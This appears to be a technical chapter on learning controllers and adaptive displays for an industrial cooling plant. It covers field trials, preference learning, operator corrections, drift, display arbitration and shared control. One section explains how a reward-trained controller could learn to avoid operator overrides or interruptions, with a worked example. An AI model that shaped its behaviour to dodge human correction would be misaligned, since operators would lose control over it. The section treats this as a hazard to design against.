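Suppose the cooling plant's model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts that the water will warm by *w* degrees for each degree added to the setpoint. If *w* is 0.5 and the controller raises the setpoint by 1 °C, the model predicts 0.5 °C of warming. The water actually warms by 0.9 °C, so the prediction was 0.4 °C too low. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (−0.4) × 1 = −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises by 0.1 × 0.8 to 0.58, and the next prediction will be closer. BCOOLER used a refined version of this rule, and its engineers retrained the model every day.

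BCOOLER used ten copies of its model, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies' predictions tend to differ more for situations that are rare in the data than for common ones, so the spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. BCOOLER then chose its settings in four steps.

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 fixed limits.
2. It predicted the power use and the 24 limited measurements for each combination.
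3. It discarded any combination that might break a limit, after adding a safety margin equal to the spread.
4. It usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted power plus spread. In 5% of decisions it instead tried a promising combination about which the copies disagreed, in order to learn more.

Suppose the cooling plant's controller compares setpoints of 7, 8 and 8.5 °C (all figures here are invented). It adds the spread of each prediction to the predicted value. At 8.5 °C, it predicts that the water would reach 8.8 °C with a spread of 0.3 °C, so it rejects that setpoint because the total of 9.1 °C is over the limit. The other two setpoints stay within the limit. At 8 °C the predicted power is 380 kW with a spread of 10 kW, and at 7 °C it is 410 kW with a spread of 5 kW. The controller chooses 8 °C because 390 kW is less than 415 kW.

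Operators should know about the experiments in the fourth step. At one decision every five minutes, a 5% rate produces about 14 experiments a day, and an operator who does not expect them may mistake them for faults. A plant can also use the model only to forecast. The screen would then show the expected water temperature for the next 15 minutes beside the trend, and the operator would choose the setpoint.

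### Accurate forecasts from a model that ignores the controls

Early versions of BCOOLER's model often ignored the settings and made predictions from the sensor readings. The training records came from a rule-based controller that had kept many settings constant, so a model could reach a low error without learning what those settings did. Such a model may be good enough to show a forecast on a screen, but it cannot choose a setpoint, because that requires predicting what would happen if the setpoint changed.

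Operators' skill can bias a model in a similar way. If the cooling plant's operators always lower the setpoint before a hot afternoon, the records will show low setpoints together with warm water, and a model might predict that lowering the setpoint warms the water.

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by testing the model's response to each setting. With help from cooling specialists, they listed a few dozen relationships that the model should have learned, for example that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. In each test, they changed one setting in a recorded situation and compared the change in the prediction with the expected change. They decided whether to release a new model mainly by the average result of these tests. They accepted a somewhat higher forecasting error to get a model that responded correctly to its settings.

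The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then trained it only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data. They could not measure how much each of these changes helped, because the live tests were too short to compare versions.

### Which learning controllers are in service

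Each of the two live tests lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It mostly kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made the comparison harder for BCOOLER. The test design was careful, but the developers measured their own system. The savings were also smaller in hot weather and at high load, so a midsummer test might have shown smaller savings.

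*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because confirmation would require a public primary source showing that the controller learns this way. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER's algorithm similar to the one used in the data centres, but they report no measurements from those data centres.

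The strongest claim that a learning controller is in routine use concerns a Japanese chemical plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a distillation column where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in those they accepted, much as in the cooling plant's *advise* mode. The controller then ran the column alone for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of field testing, and according to Control Global it has now been in use for more than four years.

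ENEOS and Yokogawa say that the controller uses about 40% less steam than manual control. This figure is harder to interpret than BCOOLER's because Control Global describes no alternation between the two kinds of control and no adjustment for weather or feedstock. The baseline is also people turning valves by hand, so part of the saving may come from automation itself rather than from learning. The controller's long period of use is better evidence that it is acceptable to the plant than that it saves 40% of the steam.

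Two other reports are less informative. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, reports 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity for a learned controller and 8.03 for a rule-based one. The learned controller broke the lower limit on chiller loading more often, though only briefly and at low demand. *Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco Achieve Breakthrough with Autonomous AI Control*, a blog post by the vendor Cambia PLC, reports several learning controllers at a Saudi gas plant, but vendor posts are weak evidence.

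None of these savings figures was independently measured. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds more generally that evidence from deployment lags behind the development of algorithms, and that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy inflate simulation results.

### Learning a preference model

The simplest preference model counts. For each upset (a disturbance that needs the operator's attention), the log records whether the operator opened page A first. The objective is an estimate of the chance of page A with the smallest expected squared error. If every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a uniform prior, the best estimate is:

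> estimated chance of page A = (times opened + 1) ÷ (upsets + 2)

After each upset, the controller adds one to the number of upsets and, if the operator opened page A, one to the count for that page. The estimate starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one upset in which the operator opens the page.

Setpoint corrections carry more information, since each gives a pair: what the controller chose and what the operator put in its place. A common method gives every setpoint a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

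> chance that the operator prefers *x* to *y* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of *x* − score of *y*))

The objective is to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the simplest case the score is a weight *v* times the temperature, so a negative *v* means that operators prefer colder water. After an operator replaces *y* with *x*, the update is:

> new *v* = old *v* + step size × (1 − predicted chance of that choice) × (*x* − *y*)

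When *v* is zero, the model assigns a 50% probability to an operator choosing 7 °C over 8 °C. If the operator then replaces 8 °C with 7 °C, a step size of 0.5 lowers *v* to −0.25, and the probability rises to 56%. A second identical correction raises it to 62%. A correction changes the model more when the model had assigned it a lower probability.

Accepted proposals are harder to learn from because the operator may have thought the setpoint ideal, found it tolerable or not checked it at all. People often follow wrong advice, as in the spacecraft simulation described earlier, so an acceptance should count for much less than a setpoint the operator typed unprompted.

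### Designing displays from operators' logs

*Adaptive User Interfaces in Complex Supervisory Tasks* (Acay, 2004) describes an early display manager of this kind, built for a simplified air traffic control task. The manager combined a statistical model of the user with a search program that tried different display settings.

A more recent method leaves the final decision to people. *Machine Learning-Supported Designing of Human–Machine Interfaces* (Bántay and Abonyi, 2024) analysed a month of alarms and operator actions from an alkylation plant, where the existing screens followed the layout of the equipment. The log held more than 200,000 events. Removing incomplete records and one alarm that kept switching on and off left about 20,000. The program split this log into episodes wherever two minutes passed without an event, then looked for sequences that occurred in many episodes and calculated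 how often one event led to the next.

Bántay and Abonyi found three typical workflows, whose events were spread over 22 displays. An operator dealing with a common problem might have to move through many screens, so they proposed a single overview display instead. They had not yet tested whether operators worked better with it. They also warned that a pattern in the log can reflect poor operating practice, which is a good reason to have plant staff review any such design.

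There is much less evidence for display managers that learn preferences than for learned setpoints. *A General Methodology for Adapting Industrial HMIs to Human Operators* (Villani, Sabattini et al., 2019) describes standard industrial interfaces as static, and the adaptive ones it proposes follow written rules about the operator's skills and condition. For *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis written with the automation company ABB, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight operators and derived principles for displays that generative AI would adapt. The principles favour constrained, predictable changes under the operator's control, but the thesis leaves testing them in a working prototype to future work.

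### Why a habit is weak evidence of a preference

Suppose the cooling plant's operators open page A first in 18 of 20 upsets. The counting rule gives 19/22, or 86%, and the display manager begins to open page A by itself. But in 6 of the 20 upsets, the operators opened page A even though the cause was not visible there, so the model has learned their error along with their habit.

Giving the model more detail makes this worse. If it keeps separate counts for the two groups of upsets, its estimate is 13/16 (81%) for the 14 in which page A showed the cause and 7/8 (88%) for the 6 in which it did not, so the estimate is higher where the page is less useful.

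The display manager can also strengthen the habit. If it opens page A in the next 20 upsets and the log counts each opening as a choice, the estimate rises to 39/42, or 93%, although operators made none of those 20 choices. The log must therefore record who opened each page, and the model should learn only from pages that operators opened themselves. The display manager still influences even those choices, because an operator who already has page A on one screen may not look for another page.

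A better solution is to change the model to predict which page helps. After each upset, an engineer could record which page showed the cause. Page A did so in 14 of the 20 upsets, so the same rule gives it 15/22, or 68%. A different page showed the cause in the other 6. Keeping these records takes an engineer's time, and 20 upsets is a small sample, but the model would no longer treat an operator's fixation on page A as a preference it should serve.

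### A learned model that selects the degree of automation

Logs also contain few dangerous situations. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) avoided this weakness in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* by questioning a simulated driver who followed another car on a single-lane road. (HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and automation jointly control equipment.) The driver was a program based on ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, remember and decide.

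The learning algorithm L* presented a simulated driver with sequences of gaps to the car ahead, measured in seconds and grouped into four levels. It recorded the acceleration the driver chose and the mental steps that led to it. When two sequences led to the same responses in every later test, it treated them as one state. It then compared its model with the driver on random sequences and corrected the model wherever their responses differed. The finished model had 13 states and 52 transitions.

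The researchers combined this model with models of the cars and of sensor errors. A program then searched for a strategy that would prevent a collision whatever the modelled driver and surroundings did. The strategy has three modes. Normally the automation accepts the driver's acceleration. It prompts the driver to reconsider if the gap or the time to a collision falls below a warning threshold, and it brakes if either falls below a lower threshold.

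The guarantee holds only if real drivers behave like the model, and the study had no human participants. The researchers proposed using failures found in simulation to improve the driver model, but did not do so in this study. The result is still useful for comparing designs before anyone uses them. For the cooling plant, engineers could test whether *advise* is enough for a simulated operator who responds slowly, without waiting for a real operator to miss an alarm.

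### What a correction can mean

When an operator replaces 8 °C with 7 °C, the log entry is the same whatever the reason, but what the controller should learn depends on that reason.

| Reason | Example in the cooling plant | What to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong action** | 8 °C is too warm for the present load | Choose a lower setpoint in this situation |
| **Wrong timing** | 8 °C is right, but half an hour too early | Wait longer before raising the setpoint |
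| **Missing context** | A compressor is about to leave for maintenance | Nothing until the maintenance schedule becomes an input |
| **Operator mistake** | The operator misread a trend | Nothing about setpoints |

The simplest way to learn why an operator made a correction is to ask. After each correction, the interface could show four buttons with possible reasons, which the operator can ignore when busy. An engineer could later review the unexplained corrections together with what happened in the plant next.

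Most methods that learn from corrections come from robotics and driving. In the basic procedure, a person watches the machine, takes over when it goes wrong and hands control back, and the program then learns from the person's actions. Because people react late, the error begins before they take over. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that marks the machine's behaviour as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person returns control. The last part of the correction counts as good because the person has repaired the situation by then.

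The length of the delay depends on the operator. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models an expert who intervenes when the sum of errors over a recent period exceeds a threshold. Suppose the water in the cooling plant is 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6 °C too warm at successive readings. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 intervenes at the second reading, when the total is 0.6, and one with a threshold of 1.0 intervenes five minutes later, at the third, when it is 1.2. A controller that ignored this difference might attribute the same fault to different setpoints, depending on who intervened.

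The timing of a correction also affects how much a controller learns from it. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) had an expert take over a simulated robot's task at six different points and trained the robot on the same amount of expert data each time. The robot's later success depended on when the expert had taken over.

A controller may also learn from the absence of a correction. *MILE* (2025) uses a model of when and how people intervene, so that the robot can also learn from when they choose not to. In a control room this works only if somebody was watching, because an operator who leaves a setpoint alone while answering the telephone has not approved it.

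Corrections can also be suboptimal, as they were in *Q-OIL* (2026), where people supervising a robot's training stepped in when its progress seemed slow. A cooling plant operator may know more about the plant than these people knew about the robot, but has just as much reason to be impatient with a slow process. Water that has not cooled ten minutes after a setpoint change may only need more time.

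Missing context is the hardest case because the program cannot represent the operator's true reason. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a correction can mislead a robot if the reason for it is not among the explanations its model allows. If the cooling plant's model has no input for maintenance, the program may link a cautious setpoint to the time of day or the weather, and then repeat that setpoint on days when all compressors are running.

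### Why a controller must not gain by avoiding interruption

If the cooling plant's controller earns reward for saving energy and none while an operator is in control, each override reduces its reward, and training will favour behaviour that makes overrides rarer. The controller might learn to propose only setpoints that operators like, or to make unpopular changes when operators are too busy to object. It could learn either behaviour from the rewards alone, without any wish to stay in control.

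Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, examined how to build a program that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if a shutdown yields zero reward, a program gains by preventing it when it expects positive reward from continuing, and by causing it when it expects negative reward.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the definition of safe interruptibility. During an interruption, the program follows a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) instead of its own. The program is safely interruptible if the policy it learns approaches the one that would earn the most reward if it were never interrupted again. Interruptions must leave it enough chances to learn, but they may become more reliable during training.

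Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, show the difference. Both keep an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, and both update it in the same way:

> new value = old value + step size × (target − old value)

The target is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one actually taken, even if an operator forced it.

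Suppose that after the controller raises the setpoint, its best next action is worth 10, but operators override the controller half the time and force an action worth only 2. Leaving the setpoint alone is worth 8 and provokes no overrides. Ignoring immediate rewards and discounting, Q-learning assigns raising the setpoint a value of 10, so the controller learns to raise it. Sarsa assigns it a value of (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6, so the controller learns to avoid overrides by leaving the setpoint alone.

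Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification, given enough exploration, and that a simple change makes Sarsa so too. The proof does not apply if designers build a penalty into the reward itself, for example by subtracting a point for each refusal. It also does not cover a process model trained, like BCOOLER's, on what happened in the next 15 minutes. If an operator takes over after five minutes, the data from the remaining ten reflect the operator's choices, so the cooling plant's engineers should label such periods or leave them out of the training data.

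There is some tension between ignoring interruptions and learning from corrections, but the cooling plant can do both if it treats the corrected setpoint separately from the override. The operator's 7 °C is evidence about which setpoint suits the plant, and the controller may learn from it after a review. The override itself should not change the controller's reward. A useful check is whether the controller's new behaviour would still be an improvement if operators could not refuse it. Indifference to interruption is a modest goal, since it gives the controller no reason to give weight to the operator's judgement.

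### Drift, differences between shifts, and when to freeze learning

A controller's model can become inaccurate within months. Luo and colleagues observed several causes of this drift. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors gradually lose their calibration until someone corrects them. Engineers also made several changes during the tests to the software that passed BCOOLER's settings to the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* also notes that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

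Learning can hide a fault and make it dangerous to repair. In some cases a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F in the main pipe. The setpoint was correct at the time, although an operator could easily have mistaken it for a violation of the limit. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water at 47 °F until the model learned the new readings. Maintenance staff therefore need to tell the controller's engineers before recalibrating a sensor.

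Discarding old data helps a model follow drift but also removes rare events. BCOOLER collected only about 300 examples a day, so even a month of data is a small training set. If the cooling plant kept only the last 60 days, the process model would follow a slowly fouling condenser, but the only example of a pump failure on a hot day might be deleted. One solution is to delete routine data as it ages but keep rare upsets permanently for training and testing.

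Preferences also drift, and they differ between operators. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve problems itself. A controller that learned from a shift of novices might therefore become more cautious even if the plant hadn't changed. If the cooling plant's day shift prefers 7 °C and its night shift 8 °C, a model trained on both may settle on 7.5 °C, which suits neither shift.

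Separate models for each shift only partly solve this. Dividing 20 upsets among four shifts leaves five for each. If a shift opened page A in three of its five upsets, the counting rule gives 4/7, or 57%, and one different choice would move the estimate by 14 percentage points. The screens would also behave differently depending on who was on duty, which is awkward for operators who change shifts. It is safer to let shifts differ in which page opens first, and to keep one setpoint policy for the whole plant unless there is a process reason for having two.

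Freezing means that the controller keeps running but its models stop changing. The cooling plant should freeze learning in at least these situations:

- during an upset, when the data are unusual and operators need the controller to stay predictable;
- while a sensor is faulty or a technician is recalibrating it;
- during maintenance that the models have no input for;
- while engineers are testing a version, since a model that changes during the test is no longer the one they are testing.

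The plant can still record data during a freeze, and engineers can decide afterwards which of it to use. An outdated model can still be unsafe when frozen, so if the prediction error grows, the controller should return to *advise* or hand the setpoint back to the ordinary controllers.

Outside these periods, a new model can train on the latest data while the approved one continues to control the plant. Engineers then run tests like those for BCOOLER, compare the two models' proposals on past upsets, and install the new version at a planned time with a note to operators about what has changed. BCOOLER's daily retraining suited a three-month experiment with its developers watching. A cooling plant with a small staff might do better with a monthly release, and an extra one after any repair that changes how the equipment behaves.

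## Deciding whose request takes priority on a display or a control

A trained controller adds its own requests to those already competing for the screens and the plant. Arbitration is the rule that turns competing requests into one display or one control action. Arbitration is easier for displays because a wrong page is quicker to undo than a wrong setpoint.

### An order of rank for the second screen

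On the cooling plant's first screen only the operator changes the page, so nothing competes. On the second, the following order would work.

| Rank | Request | Effect on the second screen |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Critical alarm, which needs a response within ten minutes | Its page replaces any other, even a pinned one |
| **2** | Page the operator has pinned | Stays until the operator unpins it or a critical alarm arrives |
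| **3** | Page for the task in hand | Opens if the operator has pinned nothing |
| **4** | Any other alarm | Its page opens if no page is pinned and no task is under way |
| **5** | Suggestion from the controller | Opens only if nothing else needs the screen |

A critical alarm outranks a pinned page because the operator pinned the page before knowing about the alarm. Other alarms can rank below a pinned page because every alarm also appears in a list that stays visible on both screens, and an alarm's own page only adds detail. If two alarms of the same rank arrive together, the screen shows the page for the one that leaves less time to respond. It should not alternate between them, since the operator could then read neither.

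The third rank applies only if the operator has declared the task, for example by starting a pump test from the menu. If the controller only infers a pump test from the last few key presses, the page is still a suggestion and should rank last until the operator confirms the task.

Operators and engineers should set this order together before the plant uses it, because operators know which pages they need under pressure and engineers know how quickly each fault develops. Operators can pin pages and switch off suggestions at any time during a shift. Changing an alarm's rank should require a review and a planned date, because the next shift will inherit the change. Nobody should edit the order during an upset. If a flood of alarms calls for a different order, the designers should define it in advance, and the screen should show when it applies.

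The preference model may sort the suggestions within the lowest rank, but it should never move a request to another rank. Otherwise, operators who habitually close an alarm page could train the display manager to stop opening it.

### Keeping the page in use where it is

A correct ranking can still do harm if it changes the screen at the wrong moment. The worst case, according to Bennett's study for the US Air Force, *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces* (1997), is removing information that the operator currently needs. A changing display may also prevent people from developing automatic habits, such as reading the condenser pressure in the top left corner without searching for it. In the cooling plant, if the page changes as the operator reaches for a button, the operator could stop the wrong pump.

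One remedy is to announce a page without opening it. O'Hara and Higgins give the example of an emergency procedure whose entry conditions have just been met. A blinking icon at the bottom of the screen shows that the procedure is available, and the current page stays open. The cooling plant could use such icons for anything less urgent than a critical alarm if the operator has touched the second screen in the last 20 seconds. Even for a critical alarm, the display should preserve a half-typed setpoint and provide a key that brings back the previous page.

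Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, propose a more general rule for interfaces that control swarms of drones. They rate each possible adaptation by how large its effect is and how much it disrupts the operator's work, and they prefer the one with the strongest useful effect and the least disruption. They also correct problems in a fixed order, starting with excessive workload, then poor situation awareness, then misplaced trust. Workload comes first because improving awareness or trust usually means showing more information, which an overloaded operator cannot absorb. To reduce workload, their interface can delay tasks that are not crucial or group similar ones together, so the operator switches between kinds of task less often.

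### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The best-documented attempt to manage a crew's displays in this way is the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a set of aids for a future attack and scout helicopter. Its designers meant it to behave like a capable crew member that generally followed the pilots' lead but could take the initiative when necessary. Miller and Hannen (1999) make clear in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* that the US Army sponsored the programme, although O'Hara and Higgins attribute it to the US Air Force. The Air Force had run an earlier Pilot's Associate for fighter aircraft.

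The associate kept a network of all the tasks the crew could perform, with the conditions that would start or finish each one. It detected some conditions through sensors and inferred others from the pilots' actions, because sensors could not detect every threat. For example, if a pilot began evasive manoeuvres and turned a weapon, the software might infer that someone was firing at the helicopter with small arms.

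Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the software worked out a new arrangement of the cockpit:

1. It looked up the information that each task required, in order of importance.
2. It chose pages, symbols and sounds to convey this information, and assigned them to the available displays.
3. It estimated the crew's workload with that arrangement.
4. It scored the arrangement, with penalties for missing information, unstable displays and departures from what the pilots expected.
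5. It looked for a better arrangement until time ran out, then used the best one it had found.

While the crew flew to a target, the map would show routes over a wide area. When a threat appeared, the software could remove the navigation symbols, add the threat's range and zoom in on the area around it. If the crew decided to attack, a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page.

Each pop-up window had a usual position, and the software moved it only if it would cover something more important. A window asking the crew to accept a route normally opened at the lower right of the map, but it opened elsewhere if the targets of an engagement were there. The rule balances keeping a window where pilots look for it against keeping the map visible.

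All these choices depended on the software's estimate of what the crew was doing. The designers therefore gave each pilot four small text buttons. One showed the general mission context, such as an attack. The other three showed the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate, respectively. A pilot who saw a wrong task could press its button and select the correct task, and the displays would follow the correction. O'Hara and Higgins trace the idea to observations of helicopter crews, who spent about a third of their time talking about plans, intentions and who was doing what.

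In February and March 1998, four two-pilot crews tested the associate in a full-mission simulator after two weeks of training. Each crew flew four full missions of an hour to an hour and a half, two with the associate and two with only the advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment that it worked with. They also flew 14 shorter scenarios, half in each condition. Because the researchers switched the whole associate on and off, the results cannot isolate the effect of the four-button display, although O'Hara and Higgins describe the comparison as one between flights with and without that display.

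Pilots rated the buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use". Their average workload rating was 46 points with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of their own performance on the same questionnaire did not differ significantly, but on separate questions about four kinds of mission, they rated themselves more than half a point out of five more effective with the associate. Miller suggests that on the workload questionnaire pilots may have judged their performance against what they felt they should have achieved with the equipment they had. The researchers were still analysing the objective performance data when the paper appeared, so these ratings do not establish whether pilots flew better with the associate.

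The associate was useful even though it made mistakes. Pilots reported that it sometimes switched to the displays for responding to a threat when they intended to fly past. They also corrected its display choices now and then, and wanted more predictable window positions. Even so, they found it almost always predictable, and all eight left every display function on although they could switch any of them off. Miller thinks this predictability and the four buttons may have made its occasional mistakes tolerable. The trial tested the inference of crew intent for only one task, and the pilots had well-rehearsed procedures. Cooling plant operators often do several loosely defined things at once, so their intentions may be harder to infer.

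The cooling plant could use a simple version of this display. A line at the edge of the second screen might read "Task: pump 2 test", with a button to change it. If the operator is really investigating a leak, correcting the task once would stop a whole series of unhelpful pages. Closing each page would not, because the controller would still have the wrong task.

### Weighing information against stability

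The associate's scoring rule needed weights, since showing the most useful information and keeping displays stable often conflict. In *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, Miller (2000) explains that pilots and engineers set them by paired comparison, in which people judge the relative importance of two goals at a time. ("AUI" stands for adaptive user interface.)

Suppose the cooling plant's operators judge useful information to be twice as important as a stable screen and six times as important as saving key presses, and a stable screen to be three times as important as saving key presses. The three goals are then in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When judgements are less consistent, as they usually are, the method finds the weights that fit them best.

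The display manager now chooses between keeping the pump page and replacing it with the condenser page. Each option has a score from 0 to 1 on each goal, and these scores are also invented.

| | Information (0.6) | Stability (0.3) | Key presses saved (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the pump page** | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| **Open the condenser page** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The condenser page has a slightly higher total, so it is displayed. If the operator is reading the pump page and the stability score for replacing it drops to 0, the condenser page's total falls to 0.62 and the pump page stays. Requiring a lead of at least 0.1 before any change would stop small fluctuations in the scores from switching the page back and forth.

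Such a calculation is suitable for choosing among the controller's suggestions. It should not replace the rank order, because several small advantages could then together outweigh a critical alarm.

### Etiquette rules for automation

The helicopter work also led Miller to propose rules of etiquette for adaptive interfaces. He argued that an interface that decides when and how to give people information takes part in something like a conversation, for which people already have expectations. Members of the fighter programme had similarly agreed on ten commandments, which they later reduced to two: the pilot is always in charge, and controlling the associate must take less effort than the associate saves.

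If the right page saves the cooling plant's operator two key presses and a wrong page adds three, the display manager reduces the total number of presses only when more than 60% of its pages are right. At 80%, it saves an average of one press per change (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). The true threshold for saving effort is higher than 60% because the operator also needs time to notice and understand a wrong page.

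Miller's list of 2000 had ten rules, which he called tentative. The version that O'Hara and Higgins reproduce has twelve, with new rules on taking instruction and avoiding interruptions. In paraphrase, designers should make sure that the automation does the following:

1. makes many correct moves for every error;
2. is very easy to override and correct;
3. lets the user point out an error, and then gets out of the way;
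4. does not repeat a mistake;
5. does not do something merely because it can;
6. can explain what it is doing and why;
7. can take instruction;
8. uses several channels for the same message, such as sound and text, with attention to what each one conveys;
9. adapts to differences between people, cultures and situations;
10. takes account of what the user already knows, and does not repeat itself;
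11. interrupts only when the matter is important enough;
12. is cute only as far as that helps the interaction.

Some of these rules conflict in a control room. Repeating a message as sound and text makes it harder to miss but more disruptive, so the plant should reserve this for critical alarms. Adapting the screens to each person makes them less predictable for colleagues who share them. The fourth rule is also risky for a learning controller, because the operator may reject a page that was right to show.

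The rules originally came from experience, and the evidence for them is still mostly about how people feel. *Understanding the Impact and Design of AI Teammate Etiquette* compared AI teammates that followed traditional etiquette rules with ones that ignored them. Participants trusted the polite teammates more and thought both the AI and the team performed better. However, they liked different behaviours, so a designer cannot assume that every rule will suit every operator.

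### The cost of holding messages back

Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) put the rule against interrupting to a more demanding test in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*. They built a wearable message scheduler for soldiers on foot. It estimated the wearer's workload from brain and heart recordings, then decided whether to interrupt based on that estimate and the priority of each message.

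In the experiment O'Hara and Higgins describe, participants in simulated platoon missions had to find a route, count the civilians and soldiers they saw, monitor manoeuvres and keep track of the overall situation. They also had arithmetic problems to solve as an interrupting task. Messages arrived at about three a minute in easy periods and eight a minute in hard ones. The scheduler was available in half of the scenarios. It sorted messages only when workload was high, letting high-priority ones through the communications equipment and sending the rest as text to a small computer.

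Dorneich and colleagues found that using the scheduler to hold back interruptions improved overloaded participants' performance on the priority tasks but reduced their awareness of the lower-priority ones. O'Hara and Higgins report that the researchers considered this loss acceptable because participants stayed aware of the more important information.

That trade-off may be worse in a process plant, where a low-priority message can be the first sign of a slow fault. Suppose the cooling plant's scheduler holds back a message that the condenser is transferring heat slightly less well than last week. One afternoon's delay does no harm, but if the message waits through every busy afternoon, nobody will clean the condenser. The scheduler should therefore move a message up one rank after it has waited a set time, say two hours. Once the load falls, the operator should also see a single summary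 of everything the scheduler held back. Another study in the NRC review, by Maere and colleagues (2010), suggests a simpler aid, which is to let operators control how often the automation prompts them.

### Adaptive displays and generated ones

Bennett used the term "dynamically adaptive interface" for an interface that changes its displays or controls in real time according to the operator's behaviour or physiological signals. He tested the idea in a pilot study of low-level flight with three interfaces. The conventional interface had standard displays and controls. The advanced interface had a redesigned flight display and a stick that pushed back to guide the pilot along the best path. The adaptive interface switched between the other two.

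Pilots followed the path better with the advanced and adaptive interfaces than with the conventional one, although flight timing was better with the conventional interface than with the advanced one. The advanced and adaptive interfaces did not differ significantly, so there was no evidence that adapting was better than leaving the advanced interface on. A test of an adaptive display should therefore include the best fixed display for comparison, because an improvement over an old display may only show that the new graphics are better.

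Other results are more favourable but come from different conditions. Bennett cites a 1985 experiment in which a telephone directory's menus adapted successfully to each user, although the experimenters admitted the task was highly constrained. O'Hara and Higgins describe an interface by Hou and colleagues (2007) that selected displays for a crew controlling several unmanned aircraft, based on mission changes and the operators' state. Operators had a lower workload and better situation awareness with the interface than without it.

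These systems mostly selected from displays that designers had prepared. Generative AI could compose a new one for each situation. The helicopter programme had ruled this out because pilots depended on the display conventions they had learned. Öberg reaches a similar conclusion for oil and gas plants. Her principles combine support for the operator's thinking with spatial stability, which means keeping information where operators expect it. She also cites a 2025 study in which temporary menus could take more mental effort to use than static ones. Six designers who tried the principles in a workshop found them applicable, particularly to alarm handling, where the work was familiar. The workshop did not measure how operators perform with a generated display.

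A cautious version for the cooling plant would keep every approved page fixed and reserve one panel for generated content. During an upset, the panel might show the condenser pressure, the pump vibration and the last three operator actions together. The software should copy each reading directly from the instrument, because a text generator can produce fluent text with a wrong number in it. The panel would rank as a suggestion, and its contents would not change while the operator was reading it.

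### Sharing a control by switching, blending or limits

The guiding stick in Bennett's study was both a display and a control. Its push showed the pilot where to go, and the aircraft's path depended on both that push and the pilot's input. For most controls, designers need an explicit rule for combining two commands.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review such rules for robot arms, computer cursors and rehabilitation devices. With switching, one party has control at a time and hands it over at a defined point. With blending, both parties act continuously on the same command, usually through a weighted sum:

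> u = αu_A + (1 − α)u_H

Here u_A is the controller's command, u_H is the operator's, and α is the controller's share of control, from 0 (the operator has full control) to 1 (the controller does). The review also describes parallel control, in which each party commands a different part of the task. For example, a person may position a robot's hand while the robot sets its grip strength.

A process plant can also use shared limits. The operator sets a range, and the controller may choose any value inside it. If the controller requests a value outside the range, the plant uses the nearest permitted one:

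> u = the smaller of (upper limit) and (the larger of (lower limit) and (controller's request))

Suppose that the operator wants 6.5 °C and the controller requests 8.0 °C.

| Rule | Setpoint | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching** | 6.5 °C if the operator has control, 8.0 °C if the controller has | It is clear whose command counts | The command can jump at a handover |
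| **Blending**, α = 0.5 | 7.25 °C | Changes smoothly and uses both commands | The plant may get a value that nobody asked for |
| **Limits** of 6.5 to 7.0 °C | 7.0 °C | The operator decides once, and the controller handles the details | A badly chosen range can restrict the controller for hours |

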